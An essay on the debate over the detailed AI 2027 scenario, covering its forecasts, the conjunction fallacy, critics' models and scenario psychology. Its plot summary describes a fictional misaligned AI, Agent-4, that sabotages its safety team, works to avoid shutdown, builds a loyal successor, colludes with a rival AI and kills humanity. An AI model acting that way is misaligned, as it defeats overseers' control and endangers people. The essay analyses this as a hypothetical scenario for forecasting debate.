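# Was AI 2027 Too Specific? The Dispute over Detailed AI Scenarios

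## What AI 2027 says and what its authors claimed for it

AI 2027 is a scenario, a story of one possible future, about how artificial intelligence might surpass people at every mental task before 2030 and what might happen to humanity afterwards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving the AI company OpenAI in 2024, published it online on 3 April 2025. Most earlier AI scenarios had far fewer dates and figures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers most of 2027 month by month, with details down to computer chips and approval ratings. Critics objected that nobody can know the future in such detail, and that a vivid story makes an unlikely future feel likely. The authors accepted that most of the details would turn out wrong but defended including them.

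### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. In mid-2025 AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in use. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its model Agent-2 (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and the race between the US and China tightens. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI doing AI research causes rapid AI progress. By September Agent-4 is better at that research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals other than the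 ones its makers intended. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves Agent-4. Superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain rebuilds from models whose reasoning humans can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and does what its overseers want, and a treaty with China holds. People survive and grow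 rich, though a small circle of executives and officials holds most of the power.

The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course, but they recommended neither ending. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained why they added the second in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview published in August 2026. He said the team wanted to see what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the alignment problem in two or three months, but could not make one realistic.

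AI 2027 commits to more detail than a plot summary shows. It dates the superhuman coder to March 2027 and the next three milestones to August, November and December. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. This speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is not the only bottleneck. The committee deciding what to do about Agent-4 votes 6 to 4 in both endings, but with opposite results. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, with no concern for what humans prefer.

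Confidence in these details varied widely. Lifland recalled giving the hypothesis about the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. In a footnote on the legal form of a Pentagon contract, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are "not at all confident" that the arrangement they chose is the most likely one, and that they picked something specific to make the scenario concrete.

### How the authors wrote it

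The method goes back to *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 for a workshop on short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if those events had happened, and so on up to 2026. He observed that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has in mind, whereas real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to make a point. He knew of no other trajectory that was "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible", though he fully expected real events to diverge from his story quickly. He had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or beats human experts at essentially all mental work. When he announced AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, he admitted that he had "chickened out" and stopped the earlier story at 2026.

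AI 2027 was the sequel and a much larger undertaking. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in effect war games about AI, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

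The AI 2027 team tried to include some strange events, though Lifland suspects they included too few. He told AXRP that choosing the most likely event at every step would have gone wrong. Suppose there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every time. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

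The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, raised a related worry about speed in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay it published the month the scenario launched. The worry is that a forecast built by imagining the most plausible next step each time leaves out unexpected delays. If that is right, the method leans towards early dates even when each step is reasonable.

The team published separate forecasts alongside AI 2027, covering computing power, security, AI goals, the arrival of the superhuman coder and the speed of progress after that, but the story was not simply the output of a model. According to Lifland, the computing forecast came early and went more or less directly into the story, and the work on AI goals also informed it. The forecasts of timing and speed came later, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced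 the spacing of the milestones but mostly explained reasoning already in the story.

Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the main narrative. Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined about six months later, and all three worked on every part of the content. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student working part-time, made the computing and security forecasts.

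Scott Alexander, who writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, joined as a volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the website, "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast itself, and later stressed in his blog's *Open Thread 412* that he was not an employee and did not represent the organization. Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. This matters for the charge that AI 2027 persuades by vividness, because much of the vividness came from someone who had not made the forecast.

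### Most likely year and median year

A scenario by itself carries no probability, unlike a probabilistic forecast, which states the chance that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as "a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2028". The authors had forecasts of this kind as well as a story, and much of the later confusion came from people mistaking the year in the title for the middle of those forecasts.

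Two summaries of a forecast are easy to mix up. The mode is the single most likely value, here the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two come apart when the forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example for the arrival of AGI:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
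| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving it less than a one-in-five chance. They would also think AGI almost three times as likely to arrive after 2027, or never, as by the end of that year.

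The team's median forecasts were later than the dates in the story. Alexander reported in his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other members, Alexander included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published nine months after the launch, is the fullest record. It gives AGI medians at launch of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030, three years later than in the story.

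Alexander suggested that readers think of AI 2027 as what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". This most naturally means that about 80% of possible outcomes are slower and 20% are as fast or faster. The forecaster in the table would put arrival by the end of 2027 at about the 74th percentile for speed, so a year can be the most likely one and still count as fast. MIRI drew the same distinction, and added that nobody connected with the project seemed to expect events to move as quickly as they do in the story.

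It is a little less clear which forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Alexander attributed that view to Kokotajlo. According to an appendix to the scenario, all the forecasters placed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, which is an earlier milestone than AGI. A note on the website dated 22 November 2025 calls 2027 "our modal (most likely) year" for AGI at the time of publication, with medians "somewhat longer". Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that 2027 was at or near the mode for more or less everyone on the team.

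AI 2027 treated the pace of events within 2027 differently from the date. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this pace "roughly our median guess", but thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so the change could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A reader who saw the word "median" there could easily have assumed it also applied to the year in the title.

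### A best guess, and one of many futures

AI 2027 describes itself on its website in two ways that are in tension. Its introduction says the scenario "represents our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal. But it also acknowledges that being concrete and quantitative "means depicting one of many possible futures", and calls the task impossible, comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

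Both descriptions can be true. A racing fan can name the finishing order that seems most likely in a field of ten horses and still expect to be wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 standard likewise ranks a story against equally detailed rivals without assigning it a probability. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 aimed to be as plausible as possible *for that level of detail*. On the large questions (rough timing, whether the AIs would be misaligned, how far governments would get involved), the team tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they filled in smaller details that they knew were unlikely.

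He gave this account sixteen months after publication, when the team had already heard the criticism, but it fits what they published at the start. In the appendices they call their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends, while from 2027 the effects of AI on AI research compound. By the autumn of 2027 in the story, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They also say there that they are "not particularly attached to this particular scenario".

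But these qualifications appear mostly in notes and appendices. The narrative itself uses a confident present tense throughout, describing the committee's vote on Agent-4 with as much certainty as the unreliable agents of mid-2025, more than two years earlier. Critics who attack the story as a prediction can cite the stated goal of accuracy, while defenders can cite the acknowledgment of many possible futures. The authors never gave a probability for the story as a whole.

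## Whether so detailed a story can be likely

Any honest estimate of the whole story's probability would have been small, because several things all happening is never more likely than any one of them happening. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), and it holds because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens. It applies whether or not A and B are related. So each detail in AI 2027, from the March date for Agent-3 to the 6–4 vote, nearly always makes the story less likely and never makes it more likely.

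The authors accept that adding detail makes a story less likely. Critics add that detail also makes the story feel more likely to readers, and experiments support this claim.

### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

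The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. To rule out that reading, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics reduced the mistake, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

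An experiment in July 1982 asked about future events, which makes it a closer comparison to AI 2027 than the Linda problem. The 115 participants were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Students showed a similar pattern when asked about a flood that would drown over a thousand people in North America. They gave it a probability of 2.2% by itself and 3.1% when the question said that an earthquake in California had caused it.

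Tversky and Kahneman say the invasion supplies a cause. People can easily judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* Russia invaded Poland, and that higher probability raises their estimate for both events together. AI 2027 consists largely of such causal links. The theft of Agent-2 tightens the race with China, and the race gives the committee a reason to keep using Agent-4. Each link makes the next event easier to believe. The warning about this effect was familiar on LessWrong long before Kokotajlo announced AI 2027 there. In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, a question interrupts an imaginary futurist's account of an arms race: "how do you know it will be China?"

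But each forecaster saw only one version of the Poland question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those who saw the bare version may simply have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was further from the truth. Similarly, if someone finishes AI 2027 more worried than before, the detail may have misled them, or they may never have considered how a company could lose control of its own AI. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

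### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The best-known attempt to put a number on AI 2027 came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025). Marcus shared the authors' worry that the world is unprepared for superhuman AI, but he considered the scenario a work of fiction, and it reminded him of Linda. His calculation has four premises:

1. The story depends on eight critical conditions.
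2. Each has a 5% chance of coming true, a figure Marcus calls generous "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous".
3. The eight are statistically independent, which he assumes for simplicity.
4. The story unfolds as told only if all eight come true.

The result is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of the race ending, in which human-like pets bred to please the AI have replaced humanity by 2035, is "indistinguishable from zero". He thought it vastly more likely that an asteroid would hit him.

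The 5% is an illustration. Marcus mentions some of the conditions he has in mind, such as making agents reliable, inventing new kinds of AI memory, and machines acquiring particular motives, but he does not estimate them one by one. The answer depends enormously on this figure:

| Chance of each step, given the steps before it | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
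| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Even so, a weaker version of his point holds. Someone who considers each step 80% likely should still put the odds at about five to one against the whole story.

The least realistic premise is that the steps are independent. In AI 2027, they depend on one another. Agent-3's superhuman coding speeds up the research that produces Agent-4, so anyone who had seen Agent-3 arrive would think Agent-4 much more likely than they would have in 2025. That is why the table uses the chance of each step *given the steps before it*. If each of the eight conditions had a 5% chance but a single breakthrough would bring all of them about, the full set would also have a 5% chance, more than a billion times Marcus's figure. Dependence can also lower the combined chance. For example, a leaked memo about a dangerous AI could lead to strict regulation that stops the later steps.

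Steve Newman, who writes about AI, raised a more concrete version of the problem. He called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. For the intelligence explosion to happen as fast as it does in the story, nearly every part of AI research has to speed up enormously, and a single bottleneck would prevent that. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied by endorsing an answer from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Once an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, Greenblatt argued, no research task remains that only humans can do well, so the many separate speed-ups come from one cause. This reduces the number of separate things that must go right, though Greenblatt granted that a shortage of computing power could still hold research back.

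The exact story does require all eight conditions to be met, but applying that requirement to anything broader is misleading. Marcus himself writes that if one step fails to arrive on time, "the entire timeline is moved back", but shortly afterwards that if any step doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". If the superhuman coder arrives in 2029 instead of 2027, the title is wrong but the danger the story describes is still ahead. Marcus expected delays of "years if not decades" and thought AI might never escape human control. He may be right about either, but multiplying the probabilities of the eight conditions does not show it.

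The first of Marcus's long shots can now be checked in part. He seriously doubted that agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and thought it far more likely that they would remain demos in need of debugging for years. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so he was wrong that agents would stay at the demo stage for years. He may still have been right about the end-of-2025 deadline, because agents that became good at research during 2026 would have missed it. But a condition that comes true, even late, is no longer a long shot, which is some reason to reconsider the odds he gave the others.

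It is most important to distinguish the exact story from the broad class of futures like it. The story's own writers have large doubts about particular details. Lifland gave the AI's goals in the story only a 10% or 20% chance. He also told AXRP that he put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, while many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If the second figure is 50% and the two details are independent, together they cut the probability of the "race" ending to between a twentieth and a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Yet neither detail matters much to the main warning. In the story, people have effectively lost control by the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI kills them, and AIs with quite different goals might also have taken control.

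It helps to count possible futures instead of judging a single one. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% broke the conjunction rule by giving the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. Suppose there are a thousand different stories in which AI ends up in control, each as detailed as AI 2027 and each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Each story is very unlikely, but the chance that one of them happens is 10%. These numbers are invented, and someone else could invent smaller ones. Multiplying the probabilities of one story's details reveals very little about the real total, which has to be estimated from evidence about the general steps, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether its makers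 can control its goals.

### A story without accidents

Max Harms thought the story contained too few unlikely events, whereas Marcus thought it contained too many. Harms, who wrote MIRI's essay on AI 2027 and spoke only for himself in it, admired the scenario and broadly shared its timing. In the future he considered most likely, people lose control of the Earth mostly in 2028. But he called the story "unrealistically smooth" because real years contain wars, terrorist attacks, sudden tariffs on computer chips and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Leaving such events out produces the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long something will take. Harms added that surprises don't cancel out, because a hardware breakthrough could not speed AI up by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could slow it down.

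He saw no easy way to fix this. Adding a couple of strange events would make the story as strange as real life, but those particular events would probably not happen. So he predicted that readers would later judge AI 2027 too fast because it had left out some unlikely event that did happen. He wished AI 2027 had said so more prominently.

Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded much of this when a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative story, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Suppose, they replied, that a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each will probably not happen, so each stays out of the scenario, but at least one of them probably will. If the three are independent, the chances are as follows:

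| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 34.3% |
| Only a market crash | 14.7% |
| Only a war over Taiwan | 14.7% |
| Only public unrest | 14.7% |
| Exactly two of them | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% |

The chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A future without shocks is still more than twice as likely as a future with only a crash, or only a war, or only unrest. A writer who wants the single most plausible story will therefore leave all three out, and will be wrong about two times in three. This is one reason the team's median dates were later than the most likely year. These figures also assume that the shocks are independent, but a war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market as well. If the three shocks always came together, the chance of at least one would fall to 30%.

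Tversky and Kahneman had described the same problem in 1983. They wrote that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem likelier than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Lifland suspected that the team had included too few strange events. But he told AXRP that if they had added more, critics could have seized on any one of them as absurd, and that exact event probably wouldn't have happened.

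Shocks also have to be large to change the dates much. The technology writer Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data center by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted his figure and pointed out that the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. That growth would offset a 17% cost increase in roughly six weeks. They thought a full recession might matter more, though not enough to change the basic trend.

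Scenario planners have looked for ways to make people expect surprises without guessing which ones. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) tested one such method in a controlled experiment. Participants in a simulated planning exercise assigned extreme values to groups of forces that might shape the future, under different wordings such as "probable" and "plausible". Derbyshire reports that the adapted method worked. The method suits a planning team considering many outcomes better than an author who has to choose what happens next.

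### What scenarios do to the people who use them

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's win–loss record showed no such effect. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment.

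It is less clear whether scenarios make people too sure of themselves. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments in the literature on scenario planning and managers' judgment, all with students. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, a sign that they had become less confident. In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), however, scenarios raised confidence. Its 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts for the next fifty years, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence at least as much as one. In the remaining experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that using scenarios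 made people less influenced by how a problem was worded.

Kuhn and Sniezek's result has the advantage of a control group, which Schoemaker's study lacked. But the two studies may have measured different activities, since Schoemaker's students developed their own scenarios while Kuhn and Sniezek gave participants ready-made ones. If that explains the different results, people who played through the AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises may have become less certain about the future, while people who read the finished story may have become more certain.

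Schoemaker also defended scenarios in a way that accepts all of Tversky and Kahneman's findings. He argued that people are usually too attached to one picture of the future, and that a vivid story counteracts this bias by making a different future seem more believable than it should. On this view, AI 2027 could improve the judgment of a reader who had never taken rapid AI progress seriously, but worsen the judgment of one who already thought about little else.

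Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own experiments with experts who were advising American transport agencies on investments in roads, railways and ports over the next thirty years. The experts judged each investment before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and again after seeing several. In a study at an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgments changed between the first round and the last, but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. After one scenario, experts favored an investment more if it had proved useful in that scenario and less if it had not. After several, they preferred more flexible options. The experiments were part of the agencies' real planning, so they had no control group, and discussion with colleagues may account for some of the change.

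The usual remedy is to offer more than one future, but this has its own problems. In two experiments on product demand and a stock market index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people who saw a best case and a worst case made more extreme forecasts for each than people who saw only one. AI 2027's two endings may exaggerate each other in the same way. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) studied political forecasters and included scenario exercises. According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, the book found that open-minded experts were the better forecasters, but their openness could confuse them into giving competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Each outcome seems plausible while a person is considering it, and nothing forces them to lower the probabilities of the others.

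None of these experiments used a story about advanced AI. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) applied the psychology to AI scenarios in security policy, though they relied on argument rather than experiment. They expected that a scenario would seem more likely the more events it contained, and that frightening scenarios would lead officials to neglect probability altogether. They still thought it was better to use fictional scenarios deliberately than to let familiar stories shape policy unnoticed. Lifland sees some of this effect as a benefit. He told AXRP that the danger "feels more pressing or real if it's a scenario" than if it is an abstract argument.

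Montgomery and Nelson also warned that readers tend to anchor on a single scenario. AI 2027's two endings only partly protect against this, because they branch after Agent-4 exists. Readers see two possible outcomes of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, but no future in which it arrives ten years later.

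## Whether the date and the numbers were falsely precise

Many people know the year in AI 2027's title without having read the scenario. Critics complained that the title and the monthly dates sounded like a confident prediction, and that the numerical model published alongside the story looked more exact than its evidence justified. Both are complaints about "false precision", which means stating a date or number more exactly than the evidence allows, though the phrase is not a quotation from the critics. The researcher Saffron Huang objected to the "very specific narrative" around the research. In a post quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang wrote that it created "an intended illusion", especially for people who had thought little about AI.

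### The year in the title

Eight days after the launch, Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, called it "very odd" to brand the forecast with the year 2027. The forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Randaly argued that if those medians were right, the warning would be "falsified immediately before it is needed". Someone who remembered only the title could decide at the end of 2027 that the warning had been a false alarm, a year or two before the danger arrived.

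The team chose the name by surveying its members after much discussion. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then his colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. He later said that only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". Even that option would have included the year in its web address, superintelligence2027.com. The title would also have fitted the contents badly, since the scenario has only a few paragraphs about what superintelligence is like.

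Lifland told AXRP that the name helped focus more attention on the arrival date than the team had expected. He didn't think this was all bad, because many readers came to believe that AI could advance quickly, which was part of the message. But some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

In its defense, the team says the text stated the uncertainty from the start. The timelines forecast, for instance, opened with a graph of three separate forecasts. But at launch the warning appeared in places such as the first footnote, as Max Harms complained in his essay for MIRI. He also pointed out that nobody connected with the project was even 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a plainer note to the website, saying "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built".

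This shows that the authors did not hide what they believed. It is a weaker answer to Randaly, who worried about people who would hear the title and never see a footnote. Another reader reassured Kokotajlo that the year would matter little in the end. This reader argued that if AI is obviously not a normal technology at the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against him, and if it still looks like one, "AI 2029" would have fared no better. That seems right about the project's eventual reputation, but people can stop listening to a warning well before then.

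### A curve that reaches infinity

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In early 2025 the best AI's horizon was about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. In the disputed model, Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

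They then needed a trend for how the horizon would grow. Every doubling takes the same time on an exponential trend, while on the team's "superexponential" trend each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland recalled giving each of these a 45% probability and something slower 10%.

The superexponential trend has a strange property. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take:

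T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

So if the first doubling takes six months, the horizon passes every finite length within 60 months. The team's central estimate for the first doubling was four and a half months, which brings infinity within 45. The starting point hardly matters. The table shows how long an AI would need to reach tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) from three different starting points, with a first doubling of six months:

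| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78 months | 45 months |
| 15 seconds | 113 months | 52 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 293 months | just under 60 months |

Within weeks of the launch, Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, changed the starting value in the team's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. He said that in the simulation even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built the trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but replied that it was never meant for so weak a starting point, where neither the data nor the argument for acceleration applies. They also preferred a second method, which depended much less on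 the trend.

The target also matters little. Lifland's target of ten years is eighty times Jurkovic's month and a half. That difference adds 38 months if every doubling takes six months, but only about 10 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The length of the first doubling and the 10% itself matter more. At 5% the 60 months become 120, and at 15% they become 40. The original model had no uncertainty in the 10%. Lifland described the choice to AXRP as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable".

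Lifland argues that AI will eventually be better than the best humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. A horizon can only become infinite by some date if its doublings get faster. He also thinks that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over a century already has most of the skills it needs for the longer tasks.

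The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, doubted the second argument. titotal wrote that an amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but that a year-long job calls for experience, and AI has far fewer long tasks to learn from. Neither side had measurements that could settle this. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, the argument does not establish when. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a curve reaching infinity in 2045 would be just as legitimate, Lifland called the dependence on intuition "an unavoidable problem currently".

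### What titotal found and what Lifland changed

In June 2025 titotal published a much longer critique after going through the model's code. titotal accepted that a superhuman coder might come soon, but objected to the impression that the model was rigorous.

Some of the model's faults were in how it fitted past data. Even its "exponential" version sped up over time, because the team added a separate boost for AI helping with AI research. When titotal ran that boost backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The data also had only eleven points, which were consistent with very different forecasts. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves,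 each with a plausible rationale, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

The simulation for the team's preferred second method had a different problem, which was that it did not use the estimate in the method's write-up. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, to estimate when AI would match the best human, and got an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The forecasters instead entered dates into the simulation by hand, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He said the fit had informed his judgment. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the hand-entered dates in one of its tables, but still thought readers would be misled.

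A graph on the website is the clearest case of false precision. It showed a smooth curve through past AI models to a superhuman coder in 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander both shared versions of it as new models came out. The team had drawn the curve to give a rough idea of the forecast, and no version of the forecasting model had produced it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that it did not represent them well, and apologized.

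Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He dropped one argument for acceleration after titotal showed that, if anything, it supported the opposite conclusion, and he accepted that the RE-Bench step perhaps did not belong in the model. He disagreed that forecasters should use only what data can confirm. He argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it amounts to assuming it has no effect, and he thought a best guess was better. He also argued that his model was still the "least bad" available and that publishing it let people like titotal find its faults. At first he wrote that the critique would not change his median much, but he later added that it might.

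He also conceded that readers could come away with the wrong impression, because the write-up had not prominently mentioned that the forecast rested on many numbers chosen by judgment. He hesitated to add a warning because some readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. His reason is understandable, but it means that some of the forecast's authority depended on readers not knowing how it had been made.

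Lifland's updated model, already on the website that June, gave the 10% a range of possible values. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, and a roughly 25–40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. A more serious error, found later, was the original model's assumption that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would go twice as fast. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort produces less progress over time. Lifland told AXRP that correcting this was one of the main reasons the team's next model gave later dates.

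### Drawing the curve by hand

If so much depends on judgment, a formula may add little. The blogger dynomight argued in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* that mathematics helps most when the rules are well understood and their consequences are complicated, as with the climate. In dynomight's view, the main time-horizon forecast in AI 2027 depended instead on how fast one line would rise on a graph, and its formula expressed little more than the belief that the line would go up. Using a formula this way makes the made-up numbers in a forecast harder to see without removing them.

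So dynomight drew 50 possible futures by hand over METR's data and counted how many reached each target:

| Task length at 80% reliability | Median date | Curves that got there by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2032 | 94% |
| 1 year | 2034 | 88% |
| 10 years | 2037 | 54% |

The median dates appear to include only the curves that reached the target. If they included all 50 curves, the median for a ten-year target could not be 2037, because barely half the curves reached that target by 2050.

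These dates are no better founded than Lifland's, but they come from a scribble, so nobody could mistake them for measurements. dynomight also thought the mathematics made AI 2027 look weaker than it was, because critics could attack the formula without addressing the main point. Even if the equations are wrong, anyone who accepts that AI able to do year-long tasks would bring AGI close should expect AGI soon unless the trend slows down.

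### How the forecasts moved

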